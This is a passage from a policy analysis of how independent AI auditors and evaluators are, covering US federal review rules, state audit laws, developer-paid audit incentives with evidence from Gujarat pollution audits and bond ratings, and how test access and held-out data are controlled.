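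Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. The exemption makes sense because a small trial can produce the evidence that a reviewer needs. However, OMB set no maximum number of months or people, so an agency could run a "pilot" for years in a large city. Some agencies do more than they have to. The VA tested its note-drafting tool and completed an impact assessment while the tool was still a pilot.

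### How independent the reviewer is

The reviewer falls short on all three of the IEEE 1012 parameters.

Technical independence is weak because the reviewer works from the team's own account of the system. M-25-21 does not give the reviewer a right to see the code or data, or require the reviewer to run any tests. A reviewer can spot that an assessment lacks a breakdown by age, but will have much more trouble spotting a data-labelling mistake that the assessment does not mention.

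The reviewer may have almost no managerial independence. They may report to the same manager as the project team, and that manager may also be the signing official. The reviewer's comments are guaranteed to reach the signing official, so the team can't suppress criticism, but this helps less if that official also writes the reviewer's performance appraisal.

M-25-21 reserves no money or staff time for reviews, so it does not guarantee the reviewer's financial independence. A manager who wants a quick launch could, without breaking any rule, give the reviewer two days to read a long assessment.

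When an agency buys its AI, the reviewer is also independent mostly of the contractor, rather than of the agency officials responsible for the system. Brookings found that contractors had at least some part in 72% of the deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed. Any federal employee can be independent of a contractor in the ordinary sense, and M-25-21 excludes only people involved in development, so the official who chose the contractor, or the one who will run the system, could apparently serve as the reviewer.

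The chief AI officer has a conflict of interest too. This official promotes AI adoption, oversees compliance, sets up the independent review, approves pilots and grants waivers. At DHS and the housing department, the chief information officer also held the post in 2025, so the same person was responsible for the department's IT and for checking its AI. The conflict predates the Trump administration. Under M-24-10, chief AI officers had to advocate for AI's benefits and could carry out the independent evaluation themselves.

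Agencies can do more than the minimum. The Department of Transportation, for example, has a committee that advises its chief AI officer on whether a use of AI could affect rights or safety, and also reports to the department's AI governance board. M-25-21 requires large agencies to have such a board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent and including members responsible for privacy and civil rights. If critical reviews went to the board, officials above the project's managers would see them, but OMB does not require this.

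### The case for keeping review in-house

Supporters of the arrangement can say that an insider knows what the system is for. A benefits official may know that claims jump every January because seasonal jobs end, and that a model trained on autumn data will wrongly flag the extra claims as fraud. An outside statistician might take weeks to learn this, or never think to ask.

Vought argues most forcefully for speed. He says agencies must remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and treats good governance as a way to adopt AI faster. Eric Ueland, an OMB deputy director, has said that slow purchasing and security checks often leave agencies with outdated technology.

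Delay can do harm. Suppose a tool that reads scans would catch five cancers a month that doctors miss, and an outside review would take two months longer than an internal one. The delay would mean ten more missed cancers. If the outside review were 5 percentage points more likely to stop a serious fault, waiting would be worthwhile only if such a fault would do more harm than 200 missed cancers (10 / 0.05). But an agency could avoid much of the delay by starting the outside review during a pilot.

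One could reasonably argue that confidentiality favors a reviewer inside the agency, though Vought does not. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the tax agency had 126 active uses of AI and left 65 of them out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. Fraudsters would like to know how a tax model chooses returns to check, and an insider can read about it without a new contract or security clearance. But agencies already let contractors build and run many of their systems, so they could also let a different contractor see the data needed to check a model.

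The last argument is that a named official who signs for the risk cannot easily blame an auditor when something goes wrong, and knowing this may make the official more careful. An outside certificate can make managers less careful if they treat it as a reason to stop thinking about the risk. The signature is a weaker safeguard when the public never sees it, though inspectors and members of Congress can ask for it.

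Agencies also need staff who can do in-house review. Brookings counted only 160 federal job advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Many recently hired specialists were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation. A small agency may have only one person who understands a model, and that person probably helped build it.

These are good reasons to involve an insider in every review, but less convincing reasons to rely only on an insider when a system affects thousands of people. OMB applies the same rule to those systems as to minor ones.

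### What agencies have reported

The best official figures come from the Biden administration. Martorana (2025), the government's chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that by 16 December 2024 agencies had completed independent evaluations for more than 70% of rights- or safety-impacting uses and impact assessments for more than 80%. The deadline had passed two weeks earlier, but OMB had granted some extensions, so not all the unfinished evaluations were violations.

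The figures for 2025 look much worse. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that tallies OMB's data, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported a completed independent review for 37 and a review in progress for 90. They gave no answer for the other 318.

Many of those 318 uses were probably not yet deployed, in which case the agencies did not have to answer. Agencies had therefore completed reviews for between 8% of uses, if all 318 were deployed, and 29% (37 of 127), if none were. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required safeguard information, so undeployed systems cannot explain all the missing answers.

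Martorana's count came just after a compliance deadline, while agencies first had to publish their 2025 inventories in January 2026, about two months before the next deadline. The figures therefore do not show that the share of reviewed systems fell from 70% to below 30%. Still, Brookings matched 175 uses that agencies had flagged in both years, and agencies had presumably evaluated many of these already. They may have thought that the old evaluations did not satisfy the new rule, or they may not have filled in the form.

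The April 2026 deadline produced some improvement. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The VA, which has nearly half of the government's high-impact uses, completed the safeguard questions for the 90 it had deployed and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

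DHS and the Justice Department had not published updates by the time of FedScoop's report. Together they had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. These included an app that immigration and other officers can use to identify people from photographs. DHS had been through a long partial shutdown, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year and about similar requirements for two years.

The agencies reported all these figures themselves, and auditors have found the inventories unreliable. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* describes a GAO audit that found the agency's disclosures incomplete. GAO does not appear to have examined the independent-review step.

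In February 2025, Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* reported an inspector general's finding that weak controls at the DHS privacy office made it more likely that required privacy reviews of AI would not happen. Privacy review is an older kind of internal review, but it could fail in the same way, since reviewers cannot comment on a system that nobody sends them.

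The Department of Agriculture (USDA) is the clearest example under the current rule. For USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), inspectors picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested high impact and asked for evidence that the department had assessed whether they were high-impact. The chief information officer's office had not done or documented the required reviews. Inspectors chose the eight by judgement, so the result can't be generalized precisely to the other uses, but the department had also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices as a whole.

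Seventy-three of the 82 operational AI uses in USDA's 2024 inventory had started without an authorization to operate. The inspectors blamed a process that prioritized adopting AI over governance and security. The department agreed to apply OMB's impact assessment template to every AI use, with a target date of 30 September 2026. It was also considering hiring an outside company to test and validate its AI.

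## Outside auditors: who chooses them, who pays them and what the law requires

The outside company that USDA was considering would not report to the department's managers, but the department would choose it, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. This is the developer-pays model, in which the organisation under assessment picks and pays its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. This is a slight exaggeration, because government institutes also test some models, but developer-pays is the usual form of outside audit.

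An auditor whom a client can replace has a reason to please that client. Suppose an auditor makes £20,000 profit on each yearly audit of a department's fraud model and expects to do five of them. If the department replaces the auditor because of a harsh first report, the auditor loses £80,000 in profit from the remaining four. This can bias the auditor without any threats from the department or lies by the auditor, since even Moore's accountants leaned towards a hypothetical client. A replaceable auditor therefore shares some of the developer's stakes, which weakens premise 2.

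### Four channels of influence

A client can influence an auditor by choosing it, paying it, giving it other business or offering future jobs. Most rules block only some of these kinds of influence.

A company that chooses its own auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five competent auditors would produce estimates of a hiring tool's error rate that are normally distributed around the true rate, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A company that knows their habits and hires the most lenient will get an estimate about 2.3 points too low on average, because the lowest of five such estimates is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The same bias arises when a developer reports the best of several tests. The company's power to replace the auditor it hires then puts further pressure on that auditor.

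The source, amount and conditions of an auditor's pay can all affect the audit. A bonus for a favourable report is the crudest form of influence. A low fixed fee can also do harm, because an auditor who loses money on thorough tests will run fewer of them. Some payment comes in kind, such as the free credits that outsiders use to test commercial AI models.

An auditor can earn more from selling a client other services than from auditing it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a partner who upset Enron's managers risked losing both fees. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress banned listed companies' auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to those companies, but the companies still pay for their own audits.

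The prospect of a job influences individual testers rather than the firm they work for. A tester who earns £60,000 a year and hopes to join an AI company for £200,000 has a reason to please that company. Rules about audit fees or how the company chooses its auditor don't remove that reason.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on having developers pay their own auditors comes from industrial pollution. Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator, which can close plants that exceed the limits.

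Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the existing system. For the other half, chosen at random, they made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
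- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The team also took its own measurements at plants under the old system, so it could check the auditors' reports there. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The team found that 59% did, so at least 52% of plants were over the limit but had a report that cleared them. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered them on both sides, so the auditors were probably making numbers up or stopping as soon as they had one that passed.

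Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors replacing worse ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, enough to move a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose if the regulator got accurate readings. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

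Because Duflo and colleagues made their changes as a package, we cannot tell how much each one contributed. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were randomly assigned, or paid them directly, since the fees came from a central pool. But the fees were also higher, and auditors knew that their work might be back-checked by someone repeating it. The back-checks may account for nearly all of the improvement. That would matter a great deal for policy, because a government can add back-checks to the developer-pays model fairly easily, whereas assigning auditors requires an institution to do it. The second-year results give some indication of the accuracy bonus's effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

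A cleaner design would have tested assignment, central payment and back-checks in every combination. It would have needed eight groups of about 59 plants each, probably too few to detect anything but large differences. The researchers instead tested whether a serious reform could work at all, which was reasonable when nobody knew.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to what the same reform would do for AI. Audits in Gujarat were cheap and false reporting was routine, so there was a lot to improve. The auditors also measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, so a second engineer with the same equipment could show that a reading was wrong. It is much harder to show that an auditor was wrong to call a fraud model's treatment of older claimants "proportionate".

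### Changing who hires and who pays

Two other studies come closer to isolating a single influence. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists, all of whom assess offenders for courts, to review the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

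Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous than did experts who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than about 80% of defence experts. The gap was wider on a psychopathy checklist, which requires judgements about traits such as remorse, than on a scale that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

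The experts were assigned to sides at random, so neither side could pick sympathetic ones, and the fee was the same for both. The remaining explanation for the gap between the two sides' experts is that they knew whom they worked for and perhaps hoped for more work from the same lawyers. Real lawyers can also choose experts whose leanings they know, so the gap in real trials could be larger. The difference between the two scales suggests that fixing the measures and the pass mark before anyone hires the auditor would be a partial remedy.

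Credit ratings provide a test of whether it matters who pays the evaluator. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies at first sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For a few years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

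*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees, which gave S&P more reason to be generous, or that were issued by weaker borrowers, who had more need of a generous rating.

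This is good evidence that payment matters, though it concerns only two agencies half a century ago. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case its higher ratings afterwards were more accurate. Besides changing who paid, the switch turned issuers into customers who could take their business elsewhere.

Neither study involved an explicit bonus for a favourable answer. This is a problem for lawmakers because the most common independence rule in the new AI laws is a ban on such bonuses.

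### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed form, the version that passed the first chamber, and may differ from the signed act.

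Under the engrossed bill, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any part of the fee depend on the results. The auditor must have relevant experience and gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must name the people involved, list their conflicts of interest and describe how the auditor manages them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

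This leaves the choice of auditor entirely to the developer, which could switch auditors every year until it found a lenient one. The ban on financial interests plainly covers shares, but it may not cover a large consulting contract. The bill also sets no waiting period before an auditor's employee can join the developer, although the report would disclose conflicts that existed during the audit.

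The auditors will mainly check whether a developer has complied with the act, including its duty to write and follow a safety framework. Because the developer writes the framework itself, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed an undemanding plan, though the required assessment of internal controls lets a conscientious auditor say more.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must publish the criteria and application requirements by 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but may not accept pay that depends on the result. They must also be operationally and managerially independent of the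 company. The agency must have procedures for suspending an organisation whose conflicts of interest impair its independence.

Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but earlier versions of the bill gave them a strong reason to do so. At first, a developer sued over injury or property damage could have used certification as a defence. Legislators weakened this to a presumption, which the person suing could try to rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. They later removed the presumption too. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit.

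Dropping the liability shield for certified developers was probably wise while developers choose their own certifiers. If a certificate saves a developer $10 million in expected damages whether the certifier was strict or lenient, the developer has a reason to choose a lenient one, which is easier to satisfy. Dropping the shield also means that fewer developers will volunteer for certification, and those that do may be the ones that expected to pass.

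The companion law, AB 1405, requires some auditors to register with the same agency. From 2029, they must do so before selling or carrying out an audit of the internal controls that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted rules, which bar an auditor from having an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a company's bias controls could not later audit them.

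Earlier versions of AB 1405 had two 12-month employment bars, and the enacted law keeps only one. The bar that was removed would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing an audit. The enacted law only forbids people to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can start discussing one with the company as soon as the audit ends.

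Legislators kept the other bar, which concerns auditors' past employment, in a narrower form. An auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if the company employed them during the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A former salesperson could probably take part, but a former member of the model's development team could not. The official summary of the enacted law does not mention this bar, so its readers could easily conclude that both bars are gone.

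The agency may adopt further independence standards, so it could perhaps restore a waiting period by regulation. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's independence rules if they meet the law's conditions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The two-page accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

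The board committee is supposed to oversee the auditors and receive their reports. For listed companies, US law goes further and makes independent directors responsible for hiring the financial auditor. This gives the auditor some independence from the managers under scrutiny, though the directors still have a duty to the company.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is fair.

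In early December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

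In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is a useful test case for evaluators that do other business with a developer. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a commercial partnership under which Accenture planned to train around 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. Accenture may well meet Anthropic's criteria, because it is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic. But a partnership on that scale would probably count as the "significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules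 out. Nothing public suggests that the partnership has affected a finding.

### Which channels the rules close

| Rule | Selection | Payment | Other business | Future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill) | Developer chooses | Developer pays; no pay tied to results | No financial interest in each other | No waiting period; conflicts disclosed |
| California SB 813 | Developer chooses from designated organisations | Developer pays market rates; no pay tied to results | Organisation must manage conflicts | No specific rule |
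| California AB 1405 | Developer chooses from registered auditors | Reasonable pay allowed | No relationship likely to impair independence; no auditing own work | No job talks during the audit |
| White House accord | Developer chooses | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

None of the four laws takes the choice of auditor away from the developer or moves payment to a central pool, which were two of the main changes in Gujarat. The laws are strongest on conflicts of interest that are easy to describe in a contract, such as owning shares or receiving success fees, but they do much less about an auditor's wish to be hired again.

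The Illinois law and the accord also address a different kind of AI from most high-impact systems. The Illinois audits apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law covers catastrophes, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A classifier that flags benefit claims or ranks job applicants would fall far below the computing threshold, even if it harmed thousands of people.

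Both California laws define AI broadly enough to include such a classifier, but neither requires an audit of it. AB 1405 regulates only auditors who check controls required by other state laws. Elsewhere, rules on consequential decisions also tend to have the developer pay the auditor, as in New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's system of notified bodies.

### Other ways to choose and pay

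**Assignment by a regulator** prevents the developer from choosing its auditor and, if the auditor serves a fixed term, from threatening to replace it. One drawback is that the assigned auditor may lack the right expertise. If only 6 of 20 registered auditors understand fraud classifiers, a random draw from the whole register would pick one who doesn't 70% of the time. The regulator would have to know enough to draw only from those six, and because AI auditors are scarce, some fields would have only one or two to choose from.

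Another cost is the time each new auditor needs to learn the system. If that takes 20 days at £1,000 a day, changing auditors every year would add £20,000 to each audit, while a three-year term would reduce that to about £6,700 a year. If the term were fixed and non-renewable, softening a report would not help the auditor keep the job.

Assigning auditors also attracts political opposition. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to some complex securities, after generous ratings had contributed to the financial crisis. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

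**Pooled fees** keep an auditor's income from depending on any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an independently managed industry fund with published criteria for assessors, such as a record of testing AI systems by attacking them. Independent management would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. A larger precedent is American accounting, where a levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the board that inspects auditors.

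Somebody has to set the levy for a pooled fund and decide how to spend it. If the contributors control those decisions, they can jointly withhold money from research they find inconvenient, just as a single client could. And if each company can still pick its auditor and send the bill to the fund, pooling does little to limit the influence that comes from choosing the auditor.

**A clearinghouse** would combine the two. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal body that accredits auditors, collects an industry fee and acts as a neutral intermediary in assigning audits. This is the closest current American proposal to the Gujarat reform, though it would need back-checks to match it.

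Because the fee would be voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could stay out and keep hiring its own auditor. The clearinghouse might then mostly examine the more careful companies. Governments could counter this by buying AI only from participants, which would give developers a reason to join even if they expected a bad report.

The Federation prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the government would also oversee the Federation's clearinghouse, so an administration that could pressure a testing agency could presumably pressure the clearinghouse over whom it accredits.

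Insurers have an interest in accurate assessments because they pay for the losses they cover. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An insurer that covered a hospital's AI could similarly test the system and charge more if it failed.

However, an insurer only cares about harm that leads to a claim, so it would overlook untraceable losses just as a developer would. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and new uses of AI have few. The option is barely available to a department like DWP, because the UK government generally bears its own risks instead of buying insurance.

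Developers can't influence **public evaluators** through selection, payment or other business. They can still influence them through the prospect of future jobs, because a government tester can leave for an AI company as easily as a private one can. Taxpayers bear the cost unless the government charges a fee, and the evaluator has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. A public evaluator may also struggle to be independent when the developer is the government. The National Audit Office is independent in such cases, but a testing unit under the same minister as DWP would not be.

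A cheaper step is for the developer to hire several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends this, and wants companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements. An evaluator who softened a finding would then risk another evaluator contradicting it. This approach requires no new institution, but two evaluators cost roughly twice as much as one, and they may share the same bias if the same company chose both.

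### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of letting developers pay their auditors argue that an auditor depends on its credibility, because no client will pay for reports that people don't believe. On this view, an auditor would be foolish to risk its whole business by being lenient to win one contract, and a developer that wants to impress customers should look for the strictest auditor whose audit it can pass.

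*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that when Arthur Andersen admitted in January 2002 that it had shredded Enron documents, the share prices of its other clients fell. Investors evidently thought an Andersen audit was now worth less. Many clients left, and the firm collapsed within the year.

But Andersen had all of this to lose beforehand. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so protecting its reputation should have been an easy decision for the firm as a whole, but it was harder for the partners in Houston, who depended much more on Enron. The few people who gain from keeping a client happy share the firm's reputation with thousands of others.

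Gujarat is a more direct test, because auditors there needed the regulator's approval to work and still filed false reports. They had reputations to protect among the plants that hired them, but those plants preferred a lenient auditor to an accurate one. S&P was famous in 1974, and its ratings still rose when issuers began to pay for them.

The argument depends on how likely an auditor is to be found out. The auditor in the earlier example would lose £80,000 in future profit by writing a harsh report. If being exposed as lenient would cost it other business worth £2 million, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 4% (£80,000 / £2 million). For a small new firm with £200,000 of other business, the threshold is 40%. Many AI auditors are small and new, and a firm that specialises in the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients.

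The chance that a bad audit will be exposed varies greatly between systems. Investigators will read the audit report if a model the auditor cleared later causes a public disaster, but hardly anyone will ask who audited a benefits model that wrongly delays payments. Concern for reputation, like a developer's own interest in accurate tests, therefore encourages careful work most where failures are visible.

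Back-checks could make up some of the difference. If a regulator repeated one audit in ten and reliably spotted lenient ones, the chance of exposure would be at least 10%, enough to deter the larger auditor but not the small one. At £80,000 an audit, this would add an average of £8,000 to the cost of each. Back-checks would work best for error rates and other figures that a second team can recalculate. They would rarely prove that an auditor had been too lenient about whether a disparity is acceptable, because two honest auditors can disagree about that.

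## Access and control of the test

If a regulator picked an auditor for DWP's advances model at random, paid the fee from a central pool and barred the auditor from later working for the department, the auditor would have no obvious reason to flatter DWP. But the auditor could not test anything until DWP handed over the model and the claims data. Premise 3, that a separated evaluator can still see and understand enough, depends on who controls the model, the data, the computing power and permission to publish.

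Evaluators of the most capable AI usually need the developer for all of these. Brundage and colleagues note that developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### What each level of access can answer

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. For the advances model, the evaluator could invent 1,000 pairs of requests, identical except that the claimant is 30 in one and 60 in the other. If the model flags only the older claimant in 30 pairs and only the younger in 10, then age alone raises the flag rate by 2 percentage points.

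If the test found no such effect, the model could still flag older people more often because of something correlated with age. The evaluator would need real requests to find that out. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the code, the model's parameters and its training data. The evaluator could then trace a disparity to particular features and retrain the model without them to see how much accuracy it loses.

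| Access | What it could reveal about the advances model | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with invented requests | Whether changing only a claimant's age changes the flag | How often the model flags real claimants of each age |
| Past requests, flags and staff decisions | Whether one group gets more flags, and whether staff refuse those requests as often | Whether the staff decided correctly |
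| Code, parameters and training data | Which features cause a disparity | How staff handle the flagged cases |
| Internal documents | Whether the team knew about a disparity and what it did | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Whether staff can guess which cases the model sent them | Anything staff do not know or will not say |

An evaluator with access listed near the bottom of this table does not necessarily have all the access listed above it. The Independent Monitoring Authority saw documents and classified data but apparently ran no tests. An engineer with all the code but no claims could explain how the model works without knowing how often it is wrong.

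Auditing researchers often say that black-box access is not enough. Adan and colleagues agree for many safety properties but add that whether it is enough depends on what the evaluation assesses. To find out only whether DWP's model flags older people more often, an evaluator needs a good sample of real requests far more than the source code.

### Keeping the test data from the developer

Held-out data is useful only while the developer cannot see it. For the advances model, an evaluator could collect requests made after the model's training period and have two experienced caseworkers judge each one without knowing whether the model had flagged it. The evaluator would store the requests and verdicts on its own computers, run the model on the requests once, and replace both before the next test.

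If the test data leaks, a model's score can rise without the model getting any better. Suppose a model is right in 80% of new cases, but its developer has trained it on 30% of the test cases and it now gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%.

NIST has run the best-established test of this kind for years. Its face-recognition evaluations work like this:

1. A developer packages its algorithm as compiled software, which a computer can run but which hides the source code, and which fits an interface that NIST publishes.
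2. The developer runs the software on a small set of sample photographs and sends NIST the software and the outputs.
3. NIST runs the software on the same samples and checks that it gets the same outputs.
4. NIST then runs it on large collections of government photographs, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, which the developer never sees.
5. NIST calculates the error rates and publishes them under the developer's name.

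In 2019 NIST used this method to study how accuracy varied between demographic groups. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Developers could not have prevented this finding by choosing easier photographs, and they did not have to reveal their code.

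NIST tests the software that a developer submits, which may differ from the product a police force buys. It does not test the force's cameras or the officers who act on a match. A developer that repeatedly submits new versions can also learn something about the hidden photographs from its scores, though NIST slows this by limiting how often each developer may submit.

Face recognition is also unusually easy to test centrally. Many companies sell software for the same task, and NIST generally knows whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers for benefit fraud, and each country has its own benefit rules. A public body could still run DWP's model on its own computers, but it would first have to pay caseworkers to determine which claims were fraudulent.

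### When the vendor runs the test

US federal agencies often buy AI without getting the code, the model or the data behind it. Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, directs these agencies to test the AI in other ways before deployment, such as by sending queries to the service and observing the outputs, or by "providing evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining results".

Under the second option, the vendor gets the test cases and reports the score, which reverses NIST's arrangement. A dishonest vendor could correct some answers by hand or run a better model than the one it sells. Even an honest vendor could test three versions and report only the best result without seeing anything wrong with that. The vendor could also keep the cases and train on them, so the agency could not safely reuse them.

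The same memorandum encourages agencies to guard against this last danger by checking, where practicable, that vendors do not rely on known test data to train their systems. It also advises agencies to write contracts that prevent vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. Pre-deployment testing is mandatory, but these steps are only recommended, so an agency could hand over its test data without following this advice and still meet the testing requirement.

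Vendor-run testing is still better than no testing, and a few simple precautions would make it much better. The agency can send the cases without the correct answers, set a short deadline, and calculate the score itself. It can then run a random sample of the same cases through the live service and compare the answers. If the vendor changed 5% of the answers in a test of 2,000 cases and the agency resubmits 100 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. This works for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so the agency would have to compare overall error rates instead.

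### Fixing the plan and the version

Evaluators can reach wrong conclusions when they have too much freedom over the test, as well as too little. Suppose an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups of claimants, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the model treats all the groups equally, the auditor has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "disparity".

The evaluator should write the test plan before anyone sees a result, as in drug trials. The plan should specify the model version, the groups to be compared, the measures, the number of cases and the size of the gap between groups that would count as a failure. The evaluator then deposits a dated copy with a third party. This protects the developer from an evaluator who searches for bad results, and the public from a developer who wants to change the pass mark afterwards. The evaluator can still investigate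 unexpected results, as long as the report labels that work as unplanned.

The evaluator must also make sure that the tested version is the one in use. If the model is a file, the evaluator and the deployer can each calculate a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. If the two codes match, the files are almost certainly identical. But DWP could run an identical file with a lower threshold for "high risk" and flag twice as many people, so the evaluator has to check the settings too. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the evaluator may never see a file, and can only resubmit a fixed set of cases from time to time and look for changes in the answers.

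Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. DWP promised in its fairness assessment to retrain the advances model. Under this principle, the assessment's figures would no longer be valid after retraining, even though claimants would see no change in how the department used the model.

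### Designing a test and running it

An evaluator can write every question in a test and still need someone else to run it. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and what counts as harm or success. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models, including the terms on which others may use them. The AEF-1 checklist is used to assess whether a particular evaluation had adequate conditions, while Adan and colleagues ask whether a given evaluator could obtain and keep such conditions at all.

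They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects dating from late 2022 to the end of 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while any African participants supplied things like translations, test tasks or medical scans. In five, African teams led the design but controlled no infrastructure. In the other three, African teams led the design and controlled at least some of the infrastructure.

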